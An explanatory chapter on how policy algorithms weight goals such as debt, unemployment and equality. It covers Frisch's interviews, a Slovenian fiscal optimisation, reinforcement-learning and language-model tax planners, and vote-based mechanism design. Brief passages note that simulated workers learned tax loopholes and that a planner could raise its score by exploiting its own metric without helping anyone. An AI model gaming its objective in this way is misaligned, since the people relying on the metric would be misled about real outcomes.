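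A wellbeing objective therefore has to count debt through its later effects on taxes, public services and the risk of a crisis. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of debt raises the chance of a crisis by 0.1 percentage points a year for 20 years, and that a crisis adds five points to unemployment for three years. One extra point of debt would then add an expected 0.001 × 20 × 15, or 0.3 points of unemployment for a year, and that would be its weight in the objective before counting interest.

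In the invented economy, extra spending of 1% of GDP lowers unemployment by 0.3 points for a year and leaves debt 0.76 points higher once output has returned to its old path. Ignoring inflation, the spending is worthwhile if the weight on debt is below 0.3/0.76, or about 0.39. If the added risk of a crisis is 0.1 percentage points, the weight is 0.3 and the algorithm spends. If the added risk is 0.2 points, the weight is 0.6 and the algorithm cuts. Nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.2, but its size is a factual question, so a minister who thinks debt should count for more can be asked which later harm the model underestimates.

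### Inferring weights from past decisions

Another approach is to infer the weights from governments' past decisions, since they have traded these goals against each other for decades. If a government accepts two more points of unemployment to lower inflation by one point, it apparently thinks a point of inflation is at least twice as bad as a point of unemployment. Designers can also ask politicians directly, as economists did for Slovenian fiscal policy, or train software on people's votes.

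A government's choice may also reflect what it expected to happen. Blanchflower and colleagues conclude that most central banks act as if unemployment mattered much less than the surveys suggest. One possible reason they give is that central bankers attribute much of the movement in unemployment to changes in its natural rate, which interest rates cannot affect. A banker who believes this will not try to reduce unemployment, however much they care about it. Similarly, a finance minister who cuts spending when unemployment is at 7% may care a great deal about debt, or may believe that the multiplier is close to zero and the cut will not reduce employment.

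Inferring weights properly therefore means estimating a policy's effects separately from the value placed on them. Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight did this in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* for Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families cash if their children attended school and had health check-ups. The programme's list alone does not show whether a family ranked high because it would benefit more than others or because officials cared more about families like it.

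Mexico introduced the programme in some randomly chosen villages before others, so the researchers could compare families who received the money with similar families who did not. They used machine learning to estimate how much different kinds of household gained. Then they looked for weights on people and on outcomes such as spending, schooling and health that would make the government's actual list the best one.

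Progresa gave priority to indigenous households, but researchers found that it gave them a lower implied weight than other households. They ranked high because they gained more from the programme, not because it valued them more. Suppose a programme ranks households by weight times benefit, and gives an indigenous household a score of 1.2 and another household a score of 1. If the indigenous household gains twice as much from the money, its weight is only 0.6 times the other's.

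This does not show that anyone in the Mexican government held that view. Officials chose families mainly by a poverty score, before they could know who would gain most. The inferred weights are the values that would justify that choice of families. They also depend on which outcomes the researchers measured. If officials cared about something else, such as keeping the peace in a village, the method would wrongly count that motive as concern for one of the measured outcomes.

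Past decisions are therefore a poor source of weights to copy, but they are useful for checking weights. They reflect mistakes, prejudice and the limits of what an office could manage, and they leave out people who never applied. If the Mexican government believed that indigenous households should count for at least as much as others, the inferred weights were a reason to move those households further up the list, whereas an algorithm trained to imitate the old list would have left them where they were.

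## A worked case: the objective function for Slovenian fiscal policy

A few economists have asked politicians directly how much weight they give to different policy goals, instead of inferring the weights from past decisions. Ragnar Frisch pioneered the method in Norway, and a group of Austrian and Slovenian economists later used a simpler version in Slovenia. Readers can follow one objective function through the group's papers, from a 2017 questionnaire to recommended tax rates for 2024 to 2030.

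### How Frisch questioned politicians

In the early 1970s, Frisch explained his method in a lecture that the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings published as *Cooperation between Politicians and Econometricians on the Formalization of Political Preferences*. An economist first drafts an objective function from general knowledge of a party's politics, then improves it through interviews. A computer finds the best policy under that function, and the economist takes the result back to the politicians. If they reject it, the economist revises the function and tries again, until they accept a result or learn that they can't have everything they asked for.

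Frisch distrusted tick-box questionnaires, so he asked people to choose between two packages, such as 10,000 unemployed with 2% growth or 23,000 unemployed with 6% growth. If a politician chose the first, Frisch would raise its unemployment figure to 16,500, halfway between the two, and ask again. Each answer halved the remaining range, until the politician had no preference between the packages. If that happened at 15,000, then 8,000 fewer unemployed people were worth 4 percentage points of growth to him.

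Frisch told people to treat the packages as gifts from Santa Claus and ignore the policies needed to produce them. At the study week where Theil presented his savings example, the French economist Maurice Allais objected that politicians don't understand econometrics. Frisch replied that this was why he asked only about their wishes, and that the economist would use a model to work out what was possible.

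In October 1970 Frisch tried the method on a senior official in Norway's finance ministry. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings transcript, the official would have given up a percentage point of growth to improve the trade balance by only 123 million kroner. Frisch traced this to the questions, which had led the official to imagine a very large trade deficit, where any improvement seemed urgent. A weight obtained this way may hold only near the situation the person had in mind. The answers were fairly consistent, though. Frisch got 0.675 when he calculated one ratio directly and about 0.72 when he derived it from two others.

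He also thought that targets should be things ordinary people can judge without training in economics, and that the function should ideally leave out anything that matters only through its effects on those things. He included the trade balance only to keep the analysis simple, and would presumably have needed the same justification to include the debt ratio.

Bjerve (1995), in *The influence of Ragnar Frisch on Macroeconomic Planning and Policy in Norway*, judged that this work remained academic and hardly influenced Norwegian planning. Few economists took it up afterwards.

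### Eight replies

*How can the preferences of policy makers be operationalised in optimum control* (Blueschke, Weyerstrass and colleagues, 2024) describes the Slovenian survey. In June and July 2017 the researchers sent 14 questionnaires, six to budget experts at the finance ministry and eight to the groups in parliament. Eight came back, and at least two of those must have come from parliament, but the published results don't separate politicians from officials.

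Respondents gave 10 marks to the most important of eight economic indicators and fewer to the others. The researchers averaged the marks and later weighted the indicators from 9 down to 2 in order of their averages.

| Target | Average mark | Weight by rank |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 9.5 | 9 |
| Debt ratio | 8.8 | 8 |
| Trade balance | 8.6 | 7 |
| Unemployment | 8.5 | 6 |
| Private consumption | 8.5 | 5 |
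| Investment | 8.3 | 4 |
| Government budget | 7.0 | 3 |
| Inflation | 6.9 | 2 |

With Frisch's packages, people had to give up some of one thing to get more of another. The Slovenian questionnaire instead asked how important each indicator was for judging the condition of the economy. An official could rate the debt ratio highly as a useful warning sign without wanting to sacrifice any jobs to lower it. Blueschke and colleagues call their method Delphi, a technique in which experts answer several rounds of questions and see feedback in between, but they left every round after the first to future work.

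Ranking also distorts the marks. Debt and unemployment are 0.3 marks apart, but their weights are 8 and 6, so ranking turns a lead of under 4% into a lead of a third. Unemployment and consumption get different weights despite having the same published mark. The gap between investment and the budget is 1.3 marks, yet it counts as a single step in the ranking. There were only eight replies, so if three respondents had each rated unemployment one mark higher, it would probably have overtaken debt and received the weight of 8.

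In the invented economy, the algorithm minimises squared deviations from targets of 88% for debt and 4% for unemployment. Weights in the ratio 8.8 to 8.5 lead to extra spending of 3.2% of GDP, compared with 2.0% for weights in the ratio 8 to 6.

### Four sets of weights

Blueschke and colleagues compared four ways of weighting the targets. The first ignored the survey answers and gave every target a weight of 1. The second gave the eight surveyed targets a weight of 2 and left three technical ones, such as potential GDP (what the economy could produce at normal capacity), at 1. The third used the marks as weights, and the fourth used the ranks. The researchers used a model of the Slovenian economy to compute the best fiscal policy for 2018 to 2030 under each weighting, then scored all four policies with equal weights so that the losses would be comparable.

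| Weights | Total on the eight surveyed targets | Loss from debt | Loss from unemployment | Loss from all targets | Loss from moving instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 8 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 87.0 | 54.7 |
| Two groups | 16 | 1.5 | 7.9 | 77.4 | 67.4 |
| Marks | 66.1 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 56.2 | 144.8 |
| Ranks | 44 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 67.8 | 107.7 |

The objective also penalises moving taxes and spending away from their desired paths. A higher total weight on the targets therefore makes the algorithm move these instruments more, whatever politicians think about debt and jobs. The losses follow this pattern closely, with a larger total giving a smaller loss from missed targets and a larger loss from moving instruments. The researchers could have isolated the effect of ranking by multiplying the rank weights by 1.5, which would have given both sets about the same total.

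Blueschke and colleagues found that the policies followed similar paths and differed mainly in how actively the instruments were used. They preferred the ranks as a compromise between respecting the survey and avoiding too much intervention. That is a judgement about how much governments should intervene, which the survey did not cover.

The paper's text gives all eight surveyed targets a weight of 2 in the two-group version, but its table of weights lists GDP growth and inflation at 1. If the computer used the numbers in the table, it gave the politicians' top priority the weight of a minor target.

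### The 2026 objective function

Neck, Blueschke and colleagues (2026), in *After the pandemic*, used the rank weights to recommend a policy for 2024 to 2030. The formula, which Neck, Blueschke and colleagues also present in their slides *Optimal Fiscal Policy for Macroeconomic Stability*, adds up squared misses for targets and instruments alike:

loss = ½ × sum over periods of [ sum over targets of weight × (outcome − ideal)² + sum over instruments of weight × (setting − ideal)² ]

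The 2026 paper also discounts later misses by 3% a year. The ideal for each variable is a path over time.

| Variable | Weight | Ideal path |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets** | | |
| GDP growth | 9 | 2.5% a year |
| Debt ratio | 8 | 71% |
| Current account surplus | 7 | 6.7% of GDP, falling 0.1 points a year |
| Unemployment | 6 | 3.4%, falling 0.05 points a year |
| Private consumption | 5 | Grows 2.5% a year |
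| Private investment | 4 | Grows 2.5% a year |
| Budget deficit | 3 | 3.5% of GDP, falling 0.1 points a year |
| Inflation | 2 | 2% |
| Level of GDP | 1 | Grows 2.5% a year |
| Potential GDP, level and growth | 1 each | Grows 4% a year |
| Public research spending, share of GDP | 1 | 0.47%, rising 0.1 points a year |
| **Instruments** | | |
| Income tax rate | 50 | 12.81%, the current average |
| Social contribution rate | 50 | 18.94%, the current average |
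| VAT rate | 1 | 22%, the current rate |
| Public consumption, public investment, transfers | 1 each | Grow 4.5% a year |
| Public research spending | 1 | Grows 5.5% a year |
| Workers with higher education | 1 | 42.1%, rising 0.2 points a quarter |
| Other revenue | 0.01 | Grows 4.5% a year |

The weights can't be read as exchange rates between percentage points because, in the 2024 version at least, the researchers first rescaled the variables according to how they behave over time. The weights of 8 and 6 therefore apply to rescaled deviations from target. GDP growth, the level of GDP, consumption and investment also overlap, since they tend to rise and fall together. Their weights add up to 19, compared with 11 for debt and the deficit and 6 for unemployment. Respondents who put growth first probably did not know that it would count several times.

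Some of the ideals conflict, so nobody should want the outcome defined as ideal. If potential GDP grew by 4% a year and actual GDP by 2.5%, by 2030 the economy would be producing about 10% less than it could, which is hard to reconcile with falling unemployment.

### How OPTCON finds the policy

The model, SLOPOL12, has 75 equations. Of these, 23 describe behaviour, such as how consumption responds to income, and the other 52 are definitions. Because the equations are not all straight lines, no formula gives the best policy directly. The OPTCON algorithm approximates it in repeated steps:

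1. It starts with a trial path for all the instruments and outcomes.
2. It replaces the model with straight-line approximations that are accurate near that path.
3. It works backwards from the last period. For that period it finds a rule that gives the best instrument settings for any state of the economy. It then does the same for the period before, taking the later rule into account, until it reaches the first period.
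4. It runs forwards from the actual starting point, applying the rules to get a new path.
5. It repeats the process around the new path until the path stops changing.

The answer is exact for a linear model, and Neck and colleagues expect it to be close for SLOPOL12, which is only mildly nonlinear. Lucas's objection applies to this model too. The best plan also changes if the planner recalculates it from a later year, a problem called time inconsistency.

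### What a weight of 50 does

Income tax and social contribution rates have a weight of 50 because they are harder to change in practice. The weights on instruments also substitute for limits, because the algorithm can't handle a rule such as "never raise VAT above 25%".

The penalty does not quite match its purpose, because it applies to the distance from the current rate rather than the change from one year to the next. A government that cut income tax by two points and kept it there for four years would incur the penalty four times for one change in the law. If it instead cut the tax, restored it, cut it again and restored it again, it would incur the penalty only twice for four changes. The Federal Reserve formula described earlier avoids this problem by penalising the change in the interest rate.

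VAT, by contrast, has a weight of 1, so the algorithm can raise it with little penalty. If a government finds it as hard to get a VAT rise through parliament as a change in income tax, it should give VAT a similar weight, and the algorithm might well recommend a different policy.

### The recommendation

Neck and colleagues compared the optimised policy with a forecast in which fiscal policy simply continued. In that forecast, unemployment and debt both rise.

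| Instrument | Forecast | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax rate | Just above 12% | About 10% in 2024–25, then gradually back up |
| Social contribution rate | 18.9% | Around 15.5% in 2024, then gradually back up |
| VAT rate | 22% | Up to about 24.7%, then back to just over 22% by 2030 |
| Public consumption | – | Well below forecast in 2024–26 |
| Public research spending | Roughly flat | More than doubles by 2030 |
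| Workers with higher education | About 41% | 47–48% by 2030 |
| Transfers and public investment | – | Close to forecast |

Under this policy, debt stays near 71% of GDP, and unemployment is lower than forecast and almost flat. The algorithm cuts labour taxes despite their weight of 50 because, in the model, a smaller gap between what employers pay and what workers take home raises employment strongly. It funds these cuts by raising VAT and reducing public consumption, because VAT does little damage to jobs and public consumption does little for output.

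The advice hardly changes when the researchers add a fall in world trade, a 50% rise in oil prices or several shocks at once. But they kept the same weights and ideals in every run, so the results don't show how the advice depends on the objective. Blueschke and colleagues mention earlier work on Austria in which the weights mattered more than the time horizon or the discount rate.

Neck and colleagues report that the best paths for research and education are the same as the ideal paths, so this part of the recommendation repeats what they chose as ideal. An education share that starts at 42.1% and rises by 0.2 points a quarter reaches the recommended 47.7% after seven years. The calculation therefore shows only that the education goal is compatible with the others in this model. A government can influence the share only indirectly, and most of the people who would graduate in the first few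 years were already students. The cut in public consumption, which includes lecturers' wages, may also harm universities.

### Choosing modest goals for debt

The ideals for debt and the deficit are undemanding. The ideal debt ratio is 71%, which is where Slovenia started and 11 points above the EU's reference value. The ideal deficit does not drop below the EU's 3% limit until 2030. Neck and colleagues explain that more ambitious goals led to austerity in most policy instruments and reduced GDP and private consumption, effects they call "politically unacceptable in Slovenia".

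In the invented economy, lowering the desired debt ratio from 88% to 60% turned a spending increase into the largest permitted cut. The respondents' second-highest priority can likewise dominate the budget or have little effect on it, depending on a number the survey did not cover. Blueschke and colleagues decided against testing other ideal paths because evaluating them would have taken too much of the policy makers' time.

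Revising the ideals after seeing the results can be sound. People often don't know what they want from a budget until they see what they would have to give up, and Frisch built his method around this. If a minister asks for much lower debt, sees the unemployment this would cause and changes her mind, the new objective describes her wishes better than the old one.

In Frisch's method, though, the politicians reject the result. Neck and colleagues do not report showing the austerity programme to anyone in government, and they propose a dialogue with policy makers as future work. They may have judged Slovenian politics correctly, but their objective still combines what policy makers want with what the economists think policy makers would accept. It would be clearer to leave the ambitious debt goal in the objective and add a separate limit on how far consumption may fall. The minister would then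 see how much debt reduction the limit prevents.

The revision also weakens one of the paper's more striking results, that unemployment can fall without worsening the budget. The researchers had already set aside the debt goals that hurt output, so the result does not show that Slovenia could lower its debt substantially with little loss of output. The article gives no figures for those earlier runs. Readers could have judged the trade-off if the figures had been published beside the final recommendation.

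### What the function leaves out

The objective includes neither life satisfaction nor the distribution of income, although Frisch's official in 1970 had weighed regional income inequality against growth and unemployment. The omission matters when a policy shifts taxes from wages to spending. If shops passed on a rise in VAT from 22% to 24.5%, a pensioner who spends €1,000 a month on fully taxed goods would pay about €20 more and gain little from lower social contributions. A worker might be much better off, but the algorithm counts only the two people's combined consumption.

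The answers are also old. Respondents rated the indicators for 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2021, but the policy starts in 2024, after a pandemic, a surge in inflation and two parliamentary elections. Inflation came last in 2017 and might rank higher now, but that would probably make little difference because fiscal policy hardly affects inflation in this model. A change in the order of debt and unemployment could matter more.

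Neck and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. Their function is meant to represent policy makers' aims rather than measure social welfare, a distinction that Frisch also drew. They claim only that the optimised policy beats business as usual by the policy makers' own standard. This reasonably answers the complaint about life satisfaction, but the claim is modest. The algorithm could have chosen to continue existing policy, so any optimiser that works properly will score at least as well. Their reply also makes the survey more important. If the function's authority comes from the people whose aims it represents, the survey should include more than eight of them, and they should set the ideal values as well as the weights.

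Their other defence, transparency, is a good one. Because they publish the weights and ideals, a reader can find the double counting of growth, the conflict between the two GDP paths and the source of the education figure. Few finance ministries let readers check a budget this way. The economists could send the current parliamentary groups two recommendations, one with the modest debt goal and one with an ambitious goal, and ask which they prefer.

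## Learning systems tested in simulated economies

Some computer scientists have responded to Lucas's objection by building simulated economies with artificial workers who learn. Unlike the households in the Slovenian model, these workers can change their behaviour when taxes change. The designers must write objectives for both the workers and the government.

### How the workers and the planner learn

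Zheng, Trott and colleagues, who worked mainly at the software company Salesforce, set the pattern for this research with *The AI Economist* (2022), first released in an earlier version in 2020. In their simulated economy, four or ten workers gather wood and stone on a grid, trade them and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on skill. Each run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year the planner, software that acts as the government, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end it divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner has data on what workers own and earn, but not on how skilled they are.

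A worker's reward rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with labour. The planner's reward is a score for the whole economy. Workers with little building skill learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build, although nobody programmed them to specialise.

Training the workers and the planner at the same time is unstable. A worker who is still acting almost at random may face high taxes and a bigger penalty for working than the small income justifies, and learn to do nothing. The planner then faces an economy in which no tax rate helps. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the penalty for working gradually, then taxes, and exposed the workers to random tax rates before the planner began to optimise. Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents Using Deep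 Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in a simulation with 100 workers, ten firms and a government. When each trained independently, they often learned nothing useful. A bad result can therefore come from a bad objective or from failed training, and it is hard to tell which. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that these methods can settle on a poor policy without any sign of failure.

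### The AI Economist's two objectives

Zheng and colleagues trained planners on two scores. One is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same. If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, productivity is 200, equality is one third and the score is 67. If taxes change this to 30, 35, 40 and 75 coins, productivity falls to 180, but equality rises to 0.74 and the score doubles to 133.

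This looks like a balance between two goals, but the algebra simplifies to something more specific. For four workers, the product always equals

score = 2 × poorest + 4/3 × second poorest + 2/3 × second richest + 0 × richest

When the richest worker gains a coin, the score doesn't change, because the fall in equality exactly cancels the rise in productivity. The richest worker's labour therefore raises the score only when taxes or trade bring coins to others. Many people who want to balance equality and productivity would probably give the richest worker's own gains some weight. The score also leaves out effort, so a coin counts the same whether it took an hour or a day to earn.

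The other score does count effort. It adds up the workers' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to their incomes, so a worker with 25 coins counts four times as much as one with 100. Because the weights always sum to 1, the score can fall when one worker gains and nobody loses, a problem that fixed weights would avoid. Suppose utility is 2 × (√coins − 1), leaving labour aside. Workers with 25 and 100 coins have utilities of 8 and 18 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a score of 10. If the richer worker's coins rise to 400 and nothing else changes, the score falls to 9.8, because the poorer worker's weight rises to 0.94.

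### Comparison with Saez's formula

Economists already had a standard answer to the planner's problem, which Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. In the form that Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, give, the best tax rate on an extra coin of income is

rate = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

Here g is the value the planner places on an extra coin for people above that income, relative to an extra coin for the average person, and a is larger when there are fewer very high incomes. The elasticity e is the percentage by which income rises when workers keep 1% more of each extra coin. With g at 0.2 and a at 2, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a tax rate of 31%, and an elasticity of 3 gives 12%.

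In the AI Economist's simulation, an ordinary regression on the workers' incomes and taxes would have estimated an elasticity of 0.87, but Saez's formula performed best with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arises because Saez assumed that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. When the tax on the best builder rose, that worker bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the poorest workers, who were far below that tax bracket.

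Zheng and colleagues gave the formula the elasticity that suited it best. In a simpler economy where Saez's assumptions hold, the planner learned almost the same tax rates as the formula. In the grid economy with open access to resources, it did better:

| Objective | Gain over Saez, 4 workers | Gain over Saez, 10 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equality × productivity | More than 12% | 8.6% |
| Utility weighted towards low incomes | More than 8% | 2% |

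In this economy, Saez's tax rates fell as income rose, while those of a simplified US income tax rose. The learned rates went up and down as income rose. With four workers, they were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and lowest on the brackets on either side. The two objectives led to similar taxes with four workers but different ones with ten, where rates were lower overall under equality times productivity. Which conventional system did better also depended on the objective, as Saez's taxes always beat the US ones on weighted utility but often lost to them on equality times productivity.

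The workers also learned to avoid tax by moving income between years. If the rate were 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that, a worker who earned 100 coins in each of two years would pay 100 in tax, while one who earned 200 in one year and nothing in the next would pay 60. This does not work when rates rise with income, and the workers did not do it under the US schedule. A finance ministry could use such a simulation to look for loopholes in a proposed tax, whether or not it agreed with the objective.

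It would be hard to persuade voters to accept the learned taxes. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep mechanism design*, a review co-written by one of the AI Economist's designers, that marginal rates in the original study were above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. They suspect that the simulated workers do not respond to taxes as people would. The objective may also omit something voters care about, such as whether a tax seems fair.

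### When more welfare means less work

Evans, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *ADAGE*, gave their planner a plainer wellbeing objective, the sum of all households' rewards. Each household's reward is

reward = log(consumption) − hours^(1 + ζ) / (1 + ζ)

where ζ sets how quickly extra hours become unpleasant. The planner chose taxes on income and assets, and raised welfare well above its level without taxes. It did so by getting households to work less. They earned higher hourly wages, consumed more and saved less, and wealth became more equal.

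This is unsurprising given the formula. With ζ at 1, a household that cuts its work from 0.6 to 0.5 of its available time gains 0.055, enough to make up for a 5% fall in consumption. But consumption rose in ADAGE, partly because taxes on assets encouraged people to spend instead of save. Lower saving eventually reduces capital and wages, so a planner with a longer horizon might not have gone as far.

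A government that targeted total hours worked would reject this policy, since the household in the example works a sixth less, but one that targeted the unemployment rate might see no conflict, because people who work shorter weeks still have jobs. The model cannot show whether they would miss the work, because its designers counted work only as a burden and left out the standing or purpose that a job can bring.

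### Language models as tax planners

In two more recent simulations, language models play both the households and the government. Karten and colleagues gave each of 100 workers a short biography, with an occupation and views on tax, and drew their skills from a distribution that matches American incomes. The planner reads a text summary of earlier tax rates and scores, then proposes changes of up to 20 percentage points in each bracket. It improves only because the software keeps adding the best results so far to its instructions, while its underlying model stays the same.

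With seven tax brackets, the planner's taxes scored 93% higher than US federal rates. Rates found by a Saez-style search that started from the planner's solution scored 114% higher. The paper's abstract reports an improvement on Saez, but in its detailed results the Saez-style taxes scored higher than the planner's in both settings tested.

The size of these gains depends heavily on how Karten and colleagues defined utility. In the seven-bracket runs, the language model also judges whether a worker with a given biography would be satisfied with the taxes. If not, the worker's utility drops by a fixed penalty, and one misplaced bracket can be enough to halve it. The planner can therefore raise measured welfare by choosing taxes that a language model predicts an entrepreneur or a teacher would approve of, without making either richer.

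The weights are also a problem, because the score divides each worker's utility by their income before tax. If that income halves and the worker's utility falls from 8 to 6, their contribution to the score rises by 50%. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the experiment, so the planner does not seem to have exploited this, but a more capable optimiser might.

In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) simulated 50 households for 120 months and scored the results by equality times productivity. From about month 40, their planner beat Saez's formula, US rates and an economy without taxes. In its instructions, they listed incomes, wealth, productivity and equality and asked for the society it considered best, but did not tell it to maximise the score. The weights therefore came from the language model's training. Two other language models produced broadly similar results, which is somewhat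 reassuring, but a minister could not read and dispute these weights as they could those in the Slovenian function.

TaxAgent's economy also had inflation of about 8% and unemployment of 2% to 5%. Neither figure affected its score.

### Nine learning methods and one assumed loss

Inflation and unemployment are the main targets in a December 2025 study of American interest rates. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, set out to compare nine learning methods. They estimated a simple linear model of the economy from quarterly data for 1955 to 2025, then had software raise, lower or hold the interest rate each quarter to minimise

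loss = (inflation − 2)² + 0.5 × (unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1 × (change in interest rate)²

This loss formula has the same form as the Federal Reserve economists' formula. TaxAgent's 8% inflation would add 36 to the loss every quarter, more than twice what 10% unemployment would add.

Tabular Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, scored best. It divides the possible conditions of the economy into 1,512 boxes and keeps a table with an estimated long-run score for each action in each box. After each quarter, it moves its estimate for the action just taken a tenth of the way towards a new one, which is the reward just received plus 99% of the best estimate for the box the economy has moved into. After many simulated quarters, the table reflects each action's later effects as well as its immediate ones.

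| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network (a neural network replaces the table) | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule (a standard interest-rate formula) | −683 | 502 |
| Never changing the rate | −715 | 409 |

The gaps are small compared with the variation between runs, and Wang and colleagues describe the difference between the top two as negligible. Doing nothing scored only 16% worse than the best method. The software was also trained and tested in the same estimated model, so the scores do not show how well it would perform if the economy changed.

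They cannot show whether the loss is the right one either. The 4.5% unemployment target is an assumption about full employment, and an especially doubtful one for data covering seventy years. The paper calls its weights "somewhat arbitrary". The weights may matter less for the ranking than one might expect, because Q-learning beat the Taylor rule on inflation and did about equally well on unemployment. With both policies held fixed, unemployment would need about twenty times the weight before the Taylor rule ranked higher. But Q-learning might have learned quite a different policy with different weights, and a central bank would still have to decide how much unemployment to accept to lower inflation.

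### Winning votes as the objective

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI company, tried to avoid choosing a welfare formula by letting people vote. Groups of four played an investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received 2 to 10. Everyone chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before a rule divided it among them.

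The table shows three rules applied to a case where the richer player puts in 5 of 10 coins and each of the others puts in both of their 2 coins. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

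Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player ends the round with 7.5 coins, including the 5 they kept, but would have had 10 by contributing nothing. A rule that is generous to the poorer players can therefore discourage richer players from contributing, which leaves less to share.

Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate thousands of earlier participants, including how they voted. The best predictor of a person's vote was how much they received relative to their starting coins. The researchers then used software to search for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. New players played ten rounds under that rule and ten under a rival, then voted for one of them. Each rule's chance of being played again equalled its share of the group's votes, so players had no reason to vote tactically.

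The winning rule paid people roughly in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. It won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, it won 47.4% against the liberal egalitarian rule, which was too close to 50% to show which rule voters preferred. It also won 62.4% of votes against human referees who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won.

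Koster and colleagues acknowledge that an objective based on majority approval can sacrifice minorities. The richer player avoided that here only because the others needed their contributions. The researchers trained another version of the software on purely self-interested simulated players, and it paid mainly the three poorer players. The richer player soon stopped contributing, everyone lost out, and the original rule won 57.2% of the vote against this version. But if someone were too ill to contribute half of their coins, the original rule would give them almost nothing, and the other three could still outvote them.

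Votes, like rankings, don't record how much each person gains or loses, so a change that gives three players one extra coin each and costs the fourth nine would probably win by three votes to one. Karten and colleagues saw something similar when their simulated workers elected the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept putting each other in charge, and the third's utility stayed about 25% lower. Koster and colleagues suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective, as constitutions do. That seems right, but somebody then has to decide which minorities to protect and how strongly, and the vote was meant to replace that kind of judgement.

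A later method, HCMD-zero, removes some of the designers' other choices, though it still counts votes by majority. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, it starts from a random rule, people vote between two versions, the system trains on the votes, and the process repeats. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong rivals that people had designed.

### Debt and job losses

The objectives of the AI Economist, ADAGE, the LLM Economist, TaxAgent and the monetary-policy comparison do not include public debt. In the AI Economist, the LLM Economist and TaxAgent, the government returns all tax revenue to households and never borrows. It cannot run a deficit to create jobs or cut spending to repay bonds, so the conflict between the three budgets in the invented economy cannot arise. The Slovenian optimiser includes debt, but its households do not learn. A finance ministry would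 want a model with both public debt and households that learn.

Few of these simulations include involuntary job loss. TaxAgent's unemployment rate is the average unwillingness to work that its households report, and no employer dismisses anyone. Tanskanen (2020), in *Deep reinforced learning enables solving rich discrete-choice life cycle models*, built a small model of Finnish social security in which people can be employed, unemployed or retired, but they choose unemployment when they value benefits and free time more than a wage. A version of the AI Economist for the Covid-19 pandemic comes closer to modelling involuntary job loss. According to Tacchetti and colleagues, it links lockdowns to unemployment, so a planner that saves lives can also put people out of work.

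If all unemployment in a simulated economy is voluntary, the obvious way to meet an employment target is to make life without a job less comfortable, for example by cutting benefits. In a real recession, the same policy would mostly hurt people who can't find work.

### Wellbeing as an assumption

Tanskanen's model shows how much a designer can decide with one number. A person's utility is the logarithm of their net income, minus 0.75 for lost free time if they work. This makes €1,800 a month from a full-time job worth the same as €850 without a job. At equal incomes, everyone in the model is better off unemployed. In the European surveys, however, unemployed people were much less satisfied than employed people in the same income group.

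The two can partly be reconciled, because someone who retires early may value the free time, while someone who has been laid off may hate it. But a planner that maximises utility in this model will treat both as enjoying their leisure. If the designer replaced the deduction of 0.75 with a bonus of 0.3 for having a job, a person would need about €2,430 without work to be as well off as on €1,800 with a job. A benefit reform that raised welfare under the original number could then lower it, even if the same people left their jobs.

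More sophisticated learning does not solve this. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner trained to infer people's hidden skills and preferences from their behaviour. In a simulation, the planner can discover only the preferences that the designers put there.

Real governments could find the search methods useful, along with the warnings about loopholes and about taxes that indirectly lower other people's incomes, if real data support them. The welfare gains, such as 8% or 93%, do not carry over, because the designers invented the units they are measured in. Before relying on one of these planners, a ministry could replace the assumed value of work with ranges estimated from surveys, one for people who chose to stop working and one for people who lost their jobs. It could then check whether the recommended policy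 changes.

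## Why a measure can improve while the goal gets worse

A ministry's algorithm can score only what somebody measures, whatever weights the ministry chooses. Statisticians designed the debt ratio, the unemployment rate and life satisfaction surveys mainly to monitor a country. A measure that works well for monitoring can fail once a government or its software tries to change the measured value.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

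Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, made this point in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. Growth in the money supply (cash plus bank deposits) had closely tracked spending and prices, so central banks were starting to use it to guide policy. Goodhart warned that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

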